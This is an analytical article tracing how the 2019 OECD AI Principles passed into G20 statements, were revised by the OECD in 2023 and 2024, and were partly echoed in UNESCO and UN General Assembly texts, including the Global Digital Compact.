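# The 2019 OECD AI Principles as a Precedent for United Nations Texts on AI

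## What the OECD adopted in May 2019

The OECD AI Principles are the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence (AI). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted them on 22 May 2019. They consist of five principles for everyone who helps build or run AI systems and five recommendations to governments. Together these form the core of a longer legal text, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) (the OECD Recommendation). The G20 group of large economies took up the principles within weeks. UN member states, which included every government that had signed the OECD text, later negotiated their own AI texts, including the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

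### Legal standing

OECD members have developed around 450 legal instruments since 1961, including Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. In 2019 the OECD still strongly expected Adherents, meaning OECD members and any non-members that formally join, to follow Recommendations. It stated that practice gave Recommendations "great moral force", that governments would do "their utmost" to implement them in full, and that a member with no intention of doing so would usually abstain. The present edition of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* uses milder wording: a Recommendation is a "political commitment", Adherents "will do their best", and the remark about abstaining is gone. Under the older custom, the signatures of all 36 members in 2019 signalled that each meant to comply.

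Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning written commitments between states that guide conduct but are not legally binding. *Guide to climate negotiations terminology* (Duvic-Paoli, Madariaga et al., 2024), a manual for UN climate negotiators, distinguishes "shall", for actions that states must take, from "should", for actions they are only advised to take. All ten provisions of the OECD Recommendation use "should", so its wording is advisory too.

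### How UN negotiators use earlier wording

The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, in its handbook on the UN General Assembly, defines "agreed language" as wording from resolutions or decisions that the UN has already adopted, and notes that delegations often fall back on it when they cannot agree on anything new. Agreed language carries more weight if it comes from a resolution adopted by consensus rather than by vote, and from the Assembly itself rather than a smaller subsidiary body.

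UN procedure also favours the older text. *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), from the UN's training institute, UNITAR, says that a delegation building on an earlier resolution must start from the adopted document and mark every change, so anyone who wants different words has to propose them openly. During the talks, delegates put disputed words in square brackets and move on. The United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions* describes a "strong convention" against reopening a passage that has provisional agreement, because one reopened phrase can easily prolong the whole negotiation.

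Under the Swiss definition, the OECD Recommendation was not agreed language at the UN in 2019, because the OECD is not a UN body and the 42 signatories made up less than a quarter of the UN's 193 members. It was agreed language only in the looser sense that those 42 governments had accepted the wording once and could comfortably propose it again. A phrase from it would fully count as agreed language only when a UN resolution repeated it.

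A UN body can also refer to an outside document by name, and the verb it chooses affects the weight of the reference. "Takes note of" is the weakest. The General Assembly reiterated in 2001 that the phrase signals neither approval nor disapproval. The UN's Legal Counsel had described one exception that year, in text that UNITAR reprints. When a report by the Secretary-General proposes action within existing resources and needs a decision, taking note of the report authorises the action. That exception concerns the UN's own reports, so it would not apply to an OECD text. The best-known use of the phrase dates from 2009, when the UN climate conference took note of the Copenhagen Accord because it could not adopt it. The verb can also decide whether money is cut in the Assembly's budget committee. The United Nations' *Administrative & Budgetary (Fifth Committee)* explains that if an advisory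 body recommends a cut and the committee "takes note" of that advice, the money stays in the budget, but if the committee "recalls" the advice, the cut goes through.

"Welcomes" is warmer than "takes note of". Duvic-Paoli and colleagues explain "welcomes" as an announcement of appreciation and support, and "endorses" as support for an idea or an earlier document. The United Nations lists "supports" among the verbs for operative paragraphs but does not define it. Its plain meaning is probably close to "endorses" and a little stronger than "welcomes", which UN bodies also use as a courtesy when a report arrives. These three verbs are much closer to each other than to "takes note of".

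### How the text was made, and why the United States signed

The OECD had worked on AI policy since 2016, when it held a foresight forum on the subject. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form an expert group to scope possible principles. The group had more than 50 members, from governments, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community. It met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February. The committee, made up of government representatives, then used the group's work to draft a Recommendation, which it approved at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation at ministerial level in May 2019.

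USCIB (2019), a council of US businesses, reported that its members had contributed directly to the principles and the recommendations through the expert group. *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse*, from the US privacy organisation EPIC, credits civil society with a key role. Most of the world's governments had no role, and complaints about this later grew. The signatories were the 36 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a reprint of the OECD's press release.

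The United States was the signatory least certain to agree. An opinion article in The Hill described its endorsement as notable at a time of "relative aversion to international agreements". Michael Kratsios, then President Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, gave the public reasons in a speech in Paris the day before the adoption, a copy of which is kept in the LittleSis database. He wanted "light touch" policy, research before regulation, and a common position among "like-minded democracies". He warned that hasty regulation would "only cede our competitive edge to authoritarian governments". Signing also required little change in US policy. The President had issued an executive order on AI a few months before, and Kratsios remarked that its policies "should sound familiar" to anyone who had read the OECD text.

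The choice of forum also mattered. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, written for the US telecommunications agency NTIA, Alexander (2019) called the OECD unique because its members share democratic values and a commitment to innovation. She argued that the United States could continue to promote "a pro-innovation agenda" there. Her argument does not seem to express enthusiasm for global rule-making in general.

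Kratsios's account of the text was selective. The words "light touch" do not appear in the text. The closest provisions concern an "agile transition" from research to deployment and adapting rules to encourage innovation and competition. He listed intellectual property and "free, fair, and reciprocal markets" among the principles at stake, though neither is in the five principles of 2019. He also left out social justice and internationally recognised labour rights, which are in them. The European Commission, whose own expert group had already produced ethics guidelines for AI, backed the same text. Governments with quite different plans for regulation could each read it as supporting their own policy.

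### The ten provisions in their 2019 wording

The OECD Council addressed most of the principles to "AI actors", meaning those with an active role in the AI system lifecycle, which runs from planning and design to retirement. "Stakeholders" is a wider term that also includes people affected by a system. The Council defined an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". The OECD has since revised the definition and several of the provisions below.

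| Provision (2019 heading) | Addressed to | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | All stakeholders | Seek good outcomes for people and the planet, such as wider inclusion, less inequality and protection of nature |
| 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness | AI actors | Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" |
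| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | AI actors | Give people enough information to know when they are dealing with AI, and to understand and challenge its outcomes |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | AI actors | Keep systems safe in normal use and foreseeable misuse, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risk at each phase |
| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors | Answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respect of the other principles |
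| 2.1 Investing in AI research and development | Governments | Consider long-term public investment, including in open datasets that respect privacy, and encourage private investment |
| 2.2 Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Governments | Develop infrastructure and ways to share AI knowledge, and consider mechanisms for the safe and fair sharing of data |
| 2.3 Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Governments | Ease the move from research to deployment, consider controlled testing, and review existing rules |
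| 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Governments | Teach people the skills to use AI, support workers who lose their jobs, and aim for a fair spread of the benefits |
| 2.5 International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Governments, "including developing countries" | Work together in the OECD and other forums, and promote global technical standards and comparable metrics |

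These provisions do not ban any use of AI or oblige governments to pass laws. Several of the verbs are weak even by diplomatic standards. Governments should "consider" public investment, and Duvic-Paoli and colleagues interpret "to consider" as a duty to reflect on an issue without necessarily acting on it. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the recommendations to governments and lets them judge whether the action is needed at all.

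The transparency principle shows how the qualifiers work. AI actors should "commit to transparency and responsible disclosure" by providing information that is meaningful, but also "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art". This information should help people understand AI systems in general and know when they are interacting with one, including at work. It should also enable people affected by a system to understand the outcome, and people harmed by it to challenge that outcome using plain information on the factors and logic behind the decision.

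Without its qualifiers, this clause would be demanding. If a bank refused a loan because of the output of a model that its own engineers could not explain, it would have to provide the model's logic or stop using the model. With the qualifiers, the bank can reply that the state of the art does not allow a fuller explanation, or that a short notice is appropriate to consumer lending. The bank still owes the customer something, so "appropriate to the context" weakens the obligation less than "as appropriate" does. But the OECD Council did not say who decides what the context requires, so in practice the bank decides.

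Similar phrases occur in four of the five principles and are a likely reason 42 governments could sign. Depending on its plans, a state could decide that the context demanded strict disclosure rules or that existing practice was enough. Business liked the result, and USCIB stressed that the principles "are not prescriptive". In 2024 the OECD added another qualifier, "where feasible and useful", to the clause.

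### Influence without binding force

The OECD expected the principles to have influence even though they are not legally binding. Its Secretary-General, Angel Gurría, predicted that they would be "a global reference point for trustworthy AI". In its press release, the OECD cited its 1980 privacy guidelines as a precedent. Those guidelines, which limit the collection and use of personal data, are not binding either, but the OECD says they underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. The release, as reprinted by AIhub, also cites the OECD's corporate governance principles as a similar case.

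This is the OECD's own assessment of its influence, and it is imprecise, since "underlie" could mean anything from copied clauses to a shared outlook. The ideas in the privacy guidelines gained legal force when legislatures wrote them into statutes that courts and regulators could apply. The precedent is a reason to expect that lawmakers and other drafters will borrow from a non-binding text, but it is much weaker evidence that companies will change their conduct because such a text exists.

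Critics of soft law object that principles without enforcement change little, and the 2019 arrangements are open to that objection. The OECD Council instructed its digital committee to write practical guidance, provide a forum for exchanging experience, monitor implementation, and report back within five years. It did not require individual Adherents to report on themselves, and it created no complaints procedure and no penalty for a government that does nothing. The companies that build AI systems signed nothing, though the Council "calls on" them to apply the principles. Duvic-Paoli and colleagues observe that accountability does not make a norm more binding but is likely to improve compliance, and the OECD Recommendation provides very little of it. Marc Rotenberg, the president of EPIC, commended the US administration for backing the OECD process but wrote in the same year that much more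 remained to be done.

However, an enforceable text was probably not achievable. The United States had come to Paris to warn against hasty regulation and was unlikely to accept penalties, and without it the standard would have lost the country with the largest AI companies. In its five-year review, the OECD concluded that Adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that it was a useful reference in national policymaking, though the OECD was assessing its own work. The lack of enforcement is a strong objection to the claim that the Recommendation would change company conduct. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that drafters elsewhere would reuse the wording, since a negotiator can copy a clause whether or not anyone enforces the original.

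## From the OECD to the G20, and the revisions of 2023 and 2024

### The G20 annex of June 2019

When the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation, six G20 countries had not signed it: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Japan, an OECD member that held the G20 presidency in 2019, brought the text to them within three weeks. On 8 and 9 June it chaired a meeting of G20 trade and digital economy ministers in Tsukuba, which produced the G20's first agreement on AI principles, according to *MIC Communication News*, a Japanese ministry newsletter.

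In their *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy*, the G20 (2019) ministers committed to "a human-centered approach to AI", guided by the G20 AI Principles, which they attached as an annex. They described the principles as non-binding and named the OECD Recommendation as the source. On 29 June, in Osaka, the G20 (2019) leaders welcomed the principles and also called them "non-binding".

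The annex, which the G20 (2019) titled *G20 AI Principles*, reproduces all ten OECD provisions. In its opening sentence, the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments. UN custom on these verbs does not govern the G20, but using both in one sentence was almost certainly deliberate. The ministers gave no reason for it. Some governments were probably content to support general values for AI actors but less willing to endorse advice on their own spending, regulation and labour policy.

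The G20 kept the OECD's wording in Principle 1.2, under which AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", so China, Russia and Saudi Arabia supported that phrase too. Alexander had valued the OECD for its members' shared democratic values, yet governments outside that group accepted the same words almost at once. Accepting them probably committed those governments to little, since the sentence concerns AI actors rather than governments and neither organisation defined "democratic values".

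The G20 left out the definitions at the start of the OECD Recommendation, so its annex uses "AI system", "AI actors" and "AI system lifecycle" without defining them. A government could therefore apply the principles to a narrow class of software without contradicting the text. The G20 also dropped the OECD's invitation to non-members to adhere and the instruction to the OECD's digital committee to monitor implementation. China or India could support the principles without adhering to the Recommendation or accepting OECD review. The annex still mentions the OECD in one place, a recommendation that governments work together "in the OECD and other global and regional fora".

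### Later G20 statements

A year later, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, the digital economy ministers stopped distinguishing between the principles and the recommendations to governments. In their declaration of 22 July 2020, the G20 (2020) ministers supported the G20 AI Principles and expressly included both parts. Each member also committed to advance them "in accordance with national priorities", which lets every government decide how far to go. Ministers rather than leaders made this change, but a negotiator could now describe all ten provisions as having G20 support.

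G20 leaders reaffirmed their commitment to the "G20 AI Principles (2019)" in New Delhi in September 2023, according to Deccan Herald's *G20 leaders call for global governance for AI*. They did so again in Johannesburg in November 2025, writing "We reaffirm the G20 AI principles" in their declaration. This time, however, the United States did not attend the summit, according to IISD's *G20 leaders push solidarity, equality, sustainability for inclusive growth* (2025), and Argentina opposed the declaration, according to allAfrica's *What Africa Stands to Gain from the Historic G20 Leaders' Declaration* (2025). Both countries had signed the OECD text in 2019.

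The wording became weaker in 2026, when the United States held the presidency. Meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September, the G20 (2026) ministers wrote that they "acknowledge the G20's previous work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles". Acknowledging earlier work recognises that it exists without renewing a commitment to it, as reaffirming it would. The G20 (2026) ministers used the same verb in a companion text on AI skills, *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives*. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) presents the outcome as a consensus of G20 ministers, but the ministers describe themselves more narrowly as "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill". All members had taken part in the Tsukuba meeting.

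The G20 ministers also agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which deal with research funding, commercialisation and adoption and mention neither the OECD nor the 2019 text. Like the OECD's recommendations to governments, they favour controlled testing and the review of existing rules. They have no counterpart to the 2019 provisions that AI actors should explain outcomes to the people affected and be accountable for their systems. They refer to "fundamental freedoms" where the 2019 text refers to human rights and democratic values, and they call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies".

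A day earlier, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) had reported that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. The US government nevertheless accepted a reference to the 2019 principles, which suggests that it sees little threat in them. The leaders' summit in Miami will take place on 14 and 15 December, according to *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026). In early December 2026, the Johannesburg declaration was therefore still the leaders' most recent statement on the principles.

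### The new definition of November 2023

The G20 continued to refer to its 2019 text while the OECD changed the original. On 8 November 2023 the OECD Council replaced the definition of an AI system. Under the 2019 definition, a system served objectives set by humans and made predictions, recommendations or decisions. The new definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input, for "explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate outputs. These outputs may be "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" and can influence "physical or virtual environments". The Council added that systems differ in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment.

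The addition of "content" probably matters most in practice. An image generator produces a picture, which is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, so a company could have argued that the 2019 definition did not cover its product. The OECD added the word to make clear that the Recommendation applies to generative AI.

The change to objectives covers models that learn from examples, which can end up with an objective that nobody wrote down. The developer of a chess program, by contrast, states its goal outright. The OECD also wanted to show that input can come from machines as well as people, and that some systems keep changing after release. It replaced "real" with "physical" partly to match the wording of other international processes.

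### The revision of May 2024

On 3 May 2024, the OECD Council made wider changes after the five-year review. The OECD (2024) described them as a response to recent developments, notably general-purpose and generative AI. The table compares the 2019 wording, which the G20 shares, with the wording OECD Adherents have used since May 2024.

| Subject | 2019 wording, shared by the OECD and the G20 | OECD wording since May 2024 |
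|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Systems should function safely in "foreseeable use or misuse" (1.4) | Safeguards should also address uses outside the intended purpose and misuse, whether intentional or not (1.2) |
| Information integrity | No provision | AI actors should address false information that AI amplifies (1.2), and mechanisms should bolster information integrity "where technically feasible" (1.4) |
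| Harmful systems | Safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" (1.2) | Mechanisms should exist to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk undue harm or show undesired behaviour (1.4) |
| Environment | The aim of "protecting natural environments" (1.1) | The same aim, plus "environmental sustainability" (1.1) |
| Interoperability | Global technical standards for interoperable AI (2.5) | The same standards, plus co-operation between governments on interoperable governance (2.3) |
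| Traceability and risk management | Part of robustness, security and safety (1.4) | Part of accountability, with a longer list of risks (1.5) |

The clause on harmful systems is the most concrete addition. Suppose a company's customer-service system begins to issue refunds that no one authorised. Under the 2019 text, the company should have kept the system safe and preserved some human control. The 2024 text adds that there should be a way to stop the system, but only "as appropriate", and it does not specify whether the developer, the company using the system, or both should provide it.

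The OECD Council paired each new clause on information integrity with respect for freedom of expression. This gives a government some basis for objecting if another state cites the principles to justify censorship, but the Council did not explain how to settle a conflict between the two aims.

Interoperability, in governance, means that different countries' rules can work together without being identical. In 2019 the OECD applied the idea mainly to data and technical standards. By 2024 many more governments were writing AI policies, and the OECD extended the idea to those policies. A company that sells the same system in several countries would benefit if a risk assessment done in one country were accepted in another. Under the new clause, governments should co-operate towards such arrangements, again "as appropriate".

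Moving traceability and risk management changed their purpose more than their content. Records of datasets and decisions, which in 2019 helped to keep a system robust and safe, have since 2024 helped to show who is answerable for it. This purpose is broader, because an investigator who suspects that a lending model discriminates needs those records even if the model works as its engineers intended. The Council also extended risk management to include co-operation with suppliers and users, and added risks to human rights, labour rights and intellectual property rights to the list. Kratsios had already counted intellectual property among the five principles in 2019, but they did not mention it until the 2024 revision.

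The revision did not make every provision stricter. In 2019 the OECD called for plain information about the factors and logic behind an outcome so that people could challenge it. Since 2024 the stated purpose of that information has been to help people understand an output. People who want to challenge an output should still receive information, but the OECD no longer specifies what kind.

Some of the evidence for the review came through the G7, a smaller group of wealthy democracies, which had started the Hiroshima Process in 2023 to deal with generative AI. When the OECD surveyed its Adherents that December, it took the questions on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI from a questionnaire for G7 members. Respondents named disinformation as one of the main risks, and the revision added clauses on it. The review's chart of risks covers only seven respondents, although the Recommendation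 had 46 Adherents at the time.

### Which version counts as agreed

The G20 does not appear to have updated its annex. In New Delhi, the leaders dated the principles to 2019. The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), from a task force meeting in Cape Town, also refers to the principles "adopted in 2019", almost 17 months after the OECD's revision. The statements from Johannesburg and Chapel Hill give no date, but neither contains new wording for the principles. The leaders' reaffirmation of "the G20 AI principles" is hard to read as acceptance of changes that only the OECD Council had made.

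The agreed version therefore depends on which governments are negotiating. OECD Adherents have agreed to the text of May 2024, and G20 members to the 2019 wording. Within the G20, the five principles have stronger support than the five recommendations, which rely on the ministers' 2020 declaration for explicit support. Neither version of the definition of an AI system has standing in the G20, because the annex never included a definition.

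UN negotiators can cite wider backing for the 2019 text than for the revised one. The 42 signatories of 2019 and the six other G20 countries make 48 governments, about a quarter of the UN's membership, and they include China, India and Russia. A delegate proposing that people should be able to challenge an AI system's outcome can point out that all 48 have supported such a provision. For a clause on decommissioning harmful systems, the delegate can cite only the OECD's Adherents, and China has never accepted that clause through the G20. The 2019 text is less useful on generative AI because its drafters wrote it before that technology became a major concern.

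### Evidence of influence

The fullest evidence that governments used the principles comes from the OECD itself. Its *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counted 41 Adherents with a national AI strategy and three more developing one. Only a few countries had one in 2017. In January 2024, the OECD's database of AI policies listed 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions. The 46 Adherents and the European Union had reported 850 of them.

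These figures show that governments became much more active on AI after 2019, but not why. Most of the Adherents are wealthy countries with large research sectors, and many would probably have written AI strategies without an OECD text. Some policies, such as the US executive order on AI, came before the Recommendation. Counting every matching policy as implementation does not distinguish governments that followed the principles from those whose existing plans had shaped the principles.

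With this method, the OECD was likely to find that national policies matched the principles. National officials report their own policies to the database, and the OECD then maps them to the principles. It found that most strategies covered inclusive growth, human-centred values, investment in research, and skills, but it would be difficult to write a national AI strategy that left out all of these. An earlier exercise, which the OECD supported for the Riyadh meeting, was equally broad, because governments could submit policies that aimed to advance the principles or simply had that effect. The ministers' annex on that exercise also cautioned that few of the policies had existed long enough to be evaluated.

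The OECD's account of its own work is sometimes generous. For example, it wrote that G20 leaders had "endorsed" the principles in 2019, when the verb they used in Osaka was "welcome". But the review also includes less flattering answers from Adherents. Some found it hard to turn such general principles into practical measures, and others lacked expertise or money. Several thought the principles would not be enough to deal with the risks of AI without regulation or other measures.

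Direct references to the principles are better evidence of their influence than matching policies are. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their national strategies drew on the principles, and Denmark and Ireland reported putting them into guidelines for the public sector. These are governments' own reports, and they do not establish that officials or companies then behaved differently.

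The clearest case of borrowing is the definition of an AI system. According to the OECD's review, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law both adopted the OECD's updated version. The Act is a regulation and the convention is a treaty, so wording from a non-binding text helped to determine which systems fall under binding rules. The OECD had predicted a similar effect in 2019, based on the example of its privacy guidelines. This is evidence of influence on the definition only, since the two laws could contain the same duties on transparency or safety if the principles had never existed. The G20 also left the definitions out of its annex, so China, India and Russia did not accept this part of the text in 2019.

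## What UN texts took from the Principles, 2020 to 2024

UN texts borrowed much less from the OECD than the EU's AI Act, which adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system almost as soon as the definition was ready. The General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024 and the Compact do not name the OECD AI Principles, and most of the wording they reuse comes from other texts.

Whether the principles served as agreed language at the UN depends on what counts as use. A citation by name is easy to check. Copied wording is good evidence only if the phrase is so distinctive that two drafters are unlikely to have written it independently. Shared ideas are weak evidence, because by 2021 many sets of AI principles called for fairness and transparency, and a UN text that does the same could have drawn on the OECD, the European Union or a general consensus.

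### The UNESCO Recommendation

Traces of the OECD text are easiest to see in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, which the agency's member states adopted in November 2021. Its preamble lists more than twenty earlier treaties, declarations and resolutions, all from the UN system, but not the OECD Recommendation or the G20 AI Principles. The member states wrote only that they were "conscious of" the many frameworks that intergovernmental organisations and others had produced, and offered no opinion of them.

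Some of the vocabulary is still recognisably the OECD's. UNESCO addressed its guidance to "AI actors" and organised it around the "AI system life cycle", terms the OECD Council had defined in 2019. The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system used the phrases "real or virtual environments" and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". UNESCO wrote "material and virtual environments" and "designed to operate with varying degrees of autonomy". So many matches in a few lines are unlikely to be a coincidence.

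UN texts also drew on sources other than the OECD. UNESCO's list of AI methods, which runs from machine learning to "search, and optimization", closely follows a 2019 definition from the European Commission's expert group. UNESCO declined to adopt a single definition, reasoning that any definition would have to change as the technology did. This was prudent, since the OECD replaced its own definition two years later.

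The borrowed wording probably entered UNESCO's recommendation while experts were drafting it. Their working paper, UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation on the ethics*, included a table of possible principles and a list of sources to consider. In UNESCO's *First version of a draft text of a recommendation on the ethics* (2020), the experts cautioned that the draft did not necessarily represent the views of member states. Governments received a revised draft that September, and 48 of them sent comments, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). When UNESCO's members adopted the text, they accepted the OECD's vocabulary as part of it, but the term "AI actors" does not occur in either of the Assembly's 2024 resolutions or in the AI provisions of the Compact.

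### Resolution 78/265 and its sources

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other countries backed the resolution (Mishra, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Its preamble takes note of the UNESCO Recommendation, the Secretary-General's 2020 roadmap for digital cooperation and the work of several UN bodies, but does not mention the OECD.

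Of the 55 countries listed as sponsors on the draft of 11 March, 30 had signed the OECD Recommendation in 2019, including the United States. These governments may have judged that a reference to the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, would lose them support elsewhere and gain them little. This is an inference from the resolution's text, because a resolution does not record the proposals that its sponsors considered and rejected. A simpler possible explanation is that the sponsors followed UN habit, since every AI initiative that the Assembly did name came from within the UN system.

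The preamble to Resolution 78/265 refers to the OECD indirectly. In December 2023 the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, cited the OECD's definition of AI in a footnote to its interim report, and the Assembly took note of that report in the resolution. This did not make the definition agreed language, because governments had not negotiated the report and taking note of it was not an endorsement. The Assembly did not provide its own definition of an AI system, and specified only that the resolution concerned systems outside the military domain.

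The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" is more recent. The three adjectives appear separately in the OECD text, where AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" and the overall aim is "trustworthy AI". The White House combined them in July 2023 in the heading for voluntary commitments by AI companies, and President Biden used them in the title of an executive order on 30 October 2023. On the same day, the G7 published guiding principles for developers of advanced AI, the main product of its Hiroshima Process, and described their purpose as promoting "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI worldwide".

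The sponsors of Resolution 78/265 took more than this phrase from the G7. Six consecutive clauses of the resolution, 6(b) to 6(g), cover the same subjects as six of the eleven G7 principles, in the same order:

- finding and reducing risks before deployment
- dealing with vulnerabilities and misuse after it
- informing the public about what systems can and cannot do
- disclosing risk management policies
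- investing in security
- labelling AI-generated content

Some of the wording is identical. Both texts call for "reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms" and refer to the "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate" use of AI systems. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, also cited the efforts of Japan, which had chaired the G7 in 2023, and of India, according to SecurityWeek.

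This gives the OECD a small share of the credit. The G7 stated that its guiding principles built on the OECD AI Principles, so OECD ideas about transparency, security and risk management could have reached the Assembly through the G7. But the G7 added the copied phrases in 2023 to deal with generative AI, and the 2019 OECD text does not mention content authentication.

The General Assembly's Resolution 78/265 refers to human rights many times but never to "democratic values", a phrase in Principle 1.2 of the OECD text. The G20, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, had supported the reference to democratic values, so a sponsor could have presented it as widely acceptable. Its omission also suggests that negotiators did not use the OECD text as their starting document.

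### The lifecycle list

The stages of the AI system lifecycle are a good test of copying, because each drafter divided the lifecycle differently.

| Text | Stages of the lifecycle |
|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation, May 2019 | Planning and design, data collection and processing, and model building; verification and validation; deployment; operation and monitoring, during which the operator may retire the system |
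| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | Research, design, development, deployment and use; also maintenance, operation, trade, financing, monitoring, evaluation, validation, end-of-use, disassembly and termination |
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | The same eleven stages in the same order |
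| The Compact, principle 8(i), September 2024 | The same eleven stages in the same order |

Of the eleven stages in Resolution 78/265, only design, deployment and operation also appear in the OECD's list. UNESCO's list has those three as well as development, use and evaluation, and its "trade" is close to the resolution's "sale" and "procurement". If the sponsors worked from either text, it was more likely UNESCO's. The OECD did not use the word "decommission" in its Recommendation until May 2024, two months after the Assembly adopted the resolution.

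The later copying is much clearer. The list in Resolution 78/265 puts sale and procurement after use, although an organisation normally buys a system before using it. Two texts are very unlikely to have arrived at this unusual order independently.

China led the negotiation of Resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. It concerns capacity-building, which means helping developing countries acquire the skills and infrastructure for AI. China's ambassador described the earlier US text as "more general" and praised the US role in the talks, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the text of Resolution 78/311, reaffirms Resolution 78/265 by name and repeats its lifecycle list. It also repeats most of the earlier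 resolution's description of trustworthy systems, including "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive". It omits the last three items in that description, which say that systems should preserve privacy, be oriented towards sustainable development, and be responsible.

This time the member states named neither the OECD Recommendation nor the UNESCO one. They did not need to, because Resolution 78/265, which the whole Assembly had accepted three months earlier, already gave them suitable agreed language. China could use it without appearing to defer to the OECD or the G7, and the United States could hardly object to its own text.

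### The drafts of the Compact

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) deals with digital technology as a whole, and AI is the subject of one of its five objectives. Diplomats from Sweden and Zambia chaired the negotiations as co-facilitators and issued a series of drafts. The first, known as the zero draft, was closer to the OECD and other outside bodies than the later drafts were.

| Version, 2024 | The OECD | The UNESCO Recommendation | The planned scientific panel on AI |
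|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Named once, on data privacy | States "commit to adhere to" it | Supports work on common "AI definitions and taxonomies" |
| First revision, 15 May | Not named | An example of "voluntary instruments" that states respect | Contributes to the same work |
| Second revision, 26 June | Not named | States take it into account among "other relevant frameworks" | Has no task on definitions |
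| Third revision, 11 July | Not named | As in June | Has no task on definitions |
| Adopted text, 22 September | Not named | As in June | Has no task on definitions |

The only mention of the OECD had little to do with the AI Principles. Under the zero draft, states would draw on privacy guidelines from "UN, OECD and other frameworks" when making rules for data. The co-facilitators almost certainly meant the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines.

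The first revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) dropped the mention of the OECD. In the same revision, the co-facilitators cut references to the African Union's convention on cyber security and data protection, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the AI Safety Summits, "Data Free Flow with Trust" (a concept Japan had promoted through the G20 in 2019), and even the UN's own privacy frameworks. By July they had also removed the names of UN programmes on AI, such as the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit. They probably wanted a shorter text with fewer names to argue about, and were not singling out the OECD.

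An idea could stay in the text after its name was dropped. The third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), again committed states to letting data "flow with trust" across borders, but without Japan's label. An idea from the OECD AI Principles could have survived in the same way, so searching only for the OECD's name could miss it.

The UNESCO Recommendation stayed in the text, but the commitment to it became weaker. UNESCO's members had agreed to apply it "on a voluntary basis", and the zero draft would have committed all UN members to adhere to it. This would have been awkward for the United States, which was outside UNESCO in 2021 and had no vote on the Recommendation. By the second revision, dated 26 June, states only had to take it into account. A government could argue that the phrase "other relevant frameworks such as" covers the OECD Recommendation, but UNESCO's is the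 only one named.

The change to the scientific panel probably mattered more for the OECD. If the panel had worked on common definitions of AI, the OECD's definition would have been an obvious starting point, because the EU was already using it and the advisory body had cited it. By late June that task had been removed, and the panel would identify gaps in knowledge instead. From July its job was to promote "scientific understanding" through assessments that draw on existing international initiatives. The panel could still use the OECD's research in those assessments, but the Compact gives nobody the job of defining AI systems.

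The drafts do not show who asked for these changes, whether any government or the OECD itself proposed citing the OECD AI Principles, or whether anyone objected. The co-facilitators planned a first reading with member states for 12 April and accepted written comments until 18 April, according to Digital Watch's record of the consultations, *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*. In its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024), Global Partners Digital, an organisation that works on human rights and technology, cited agreed language from a UN Human Rights Council resolution as authority.

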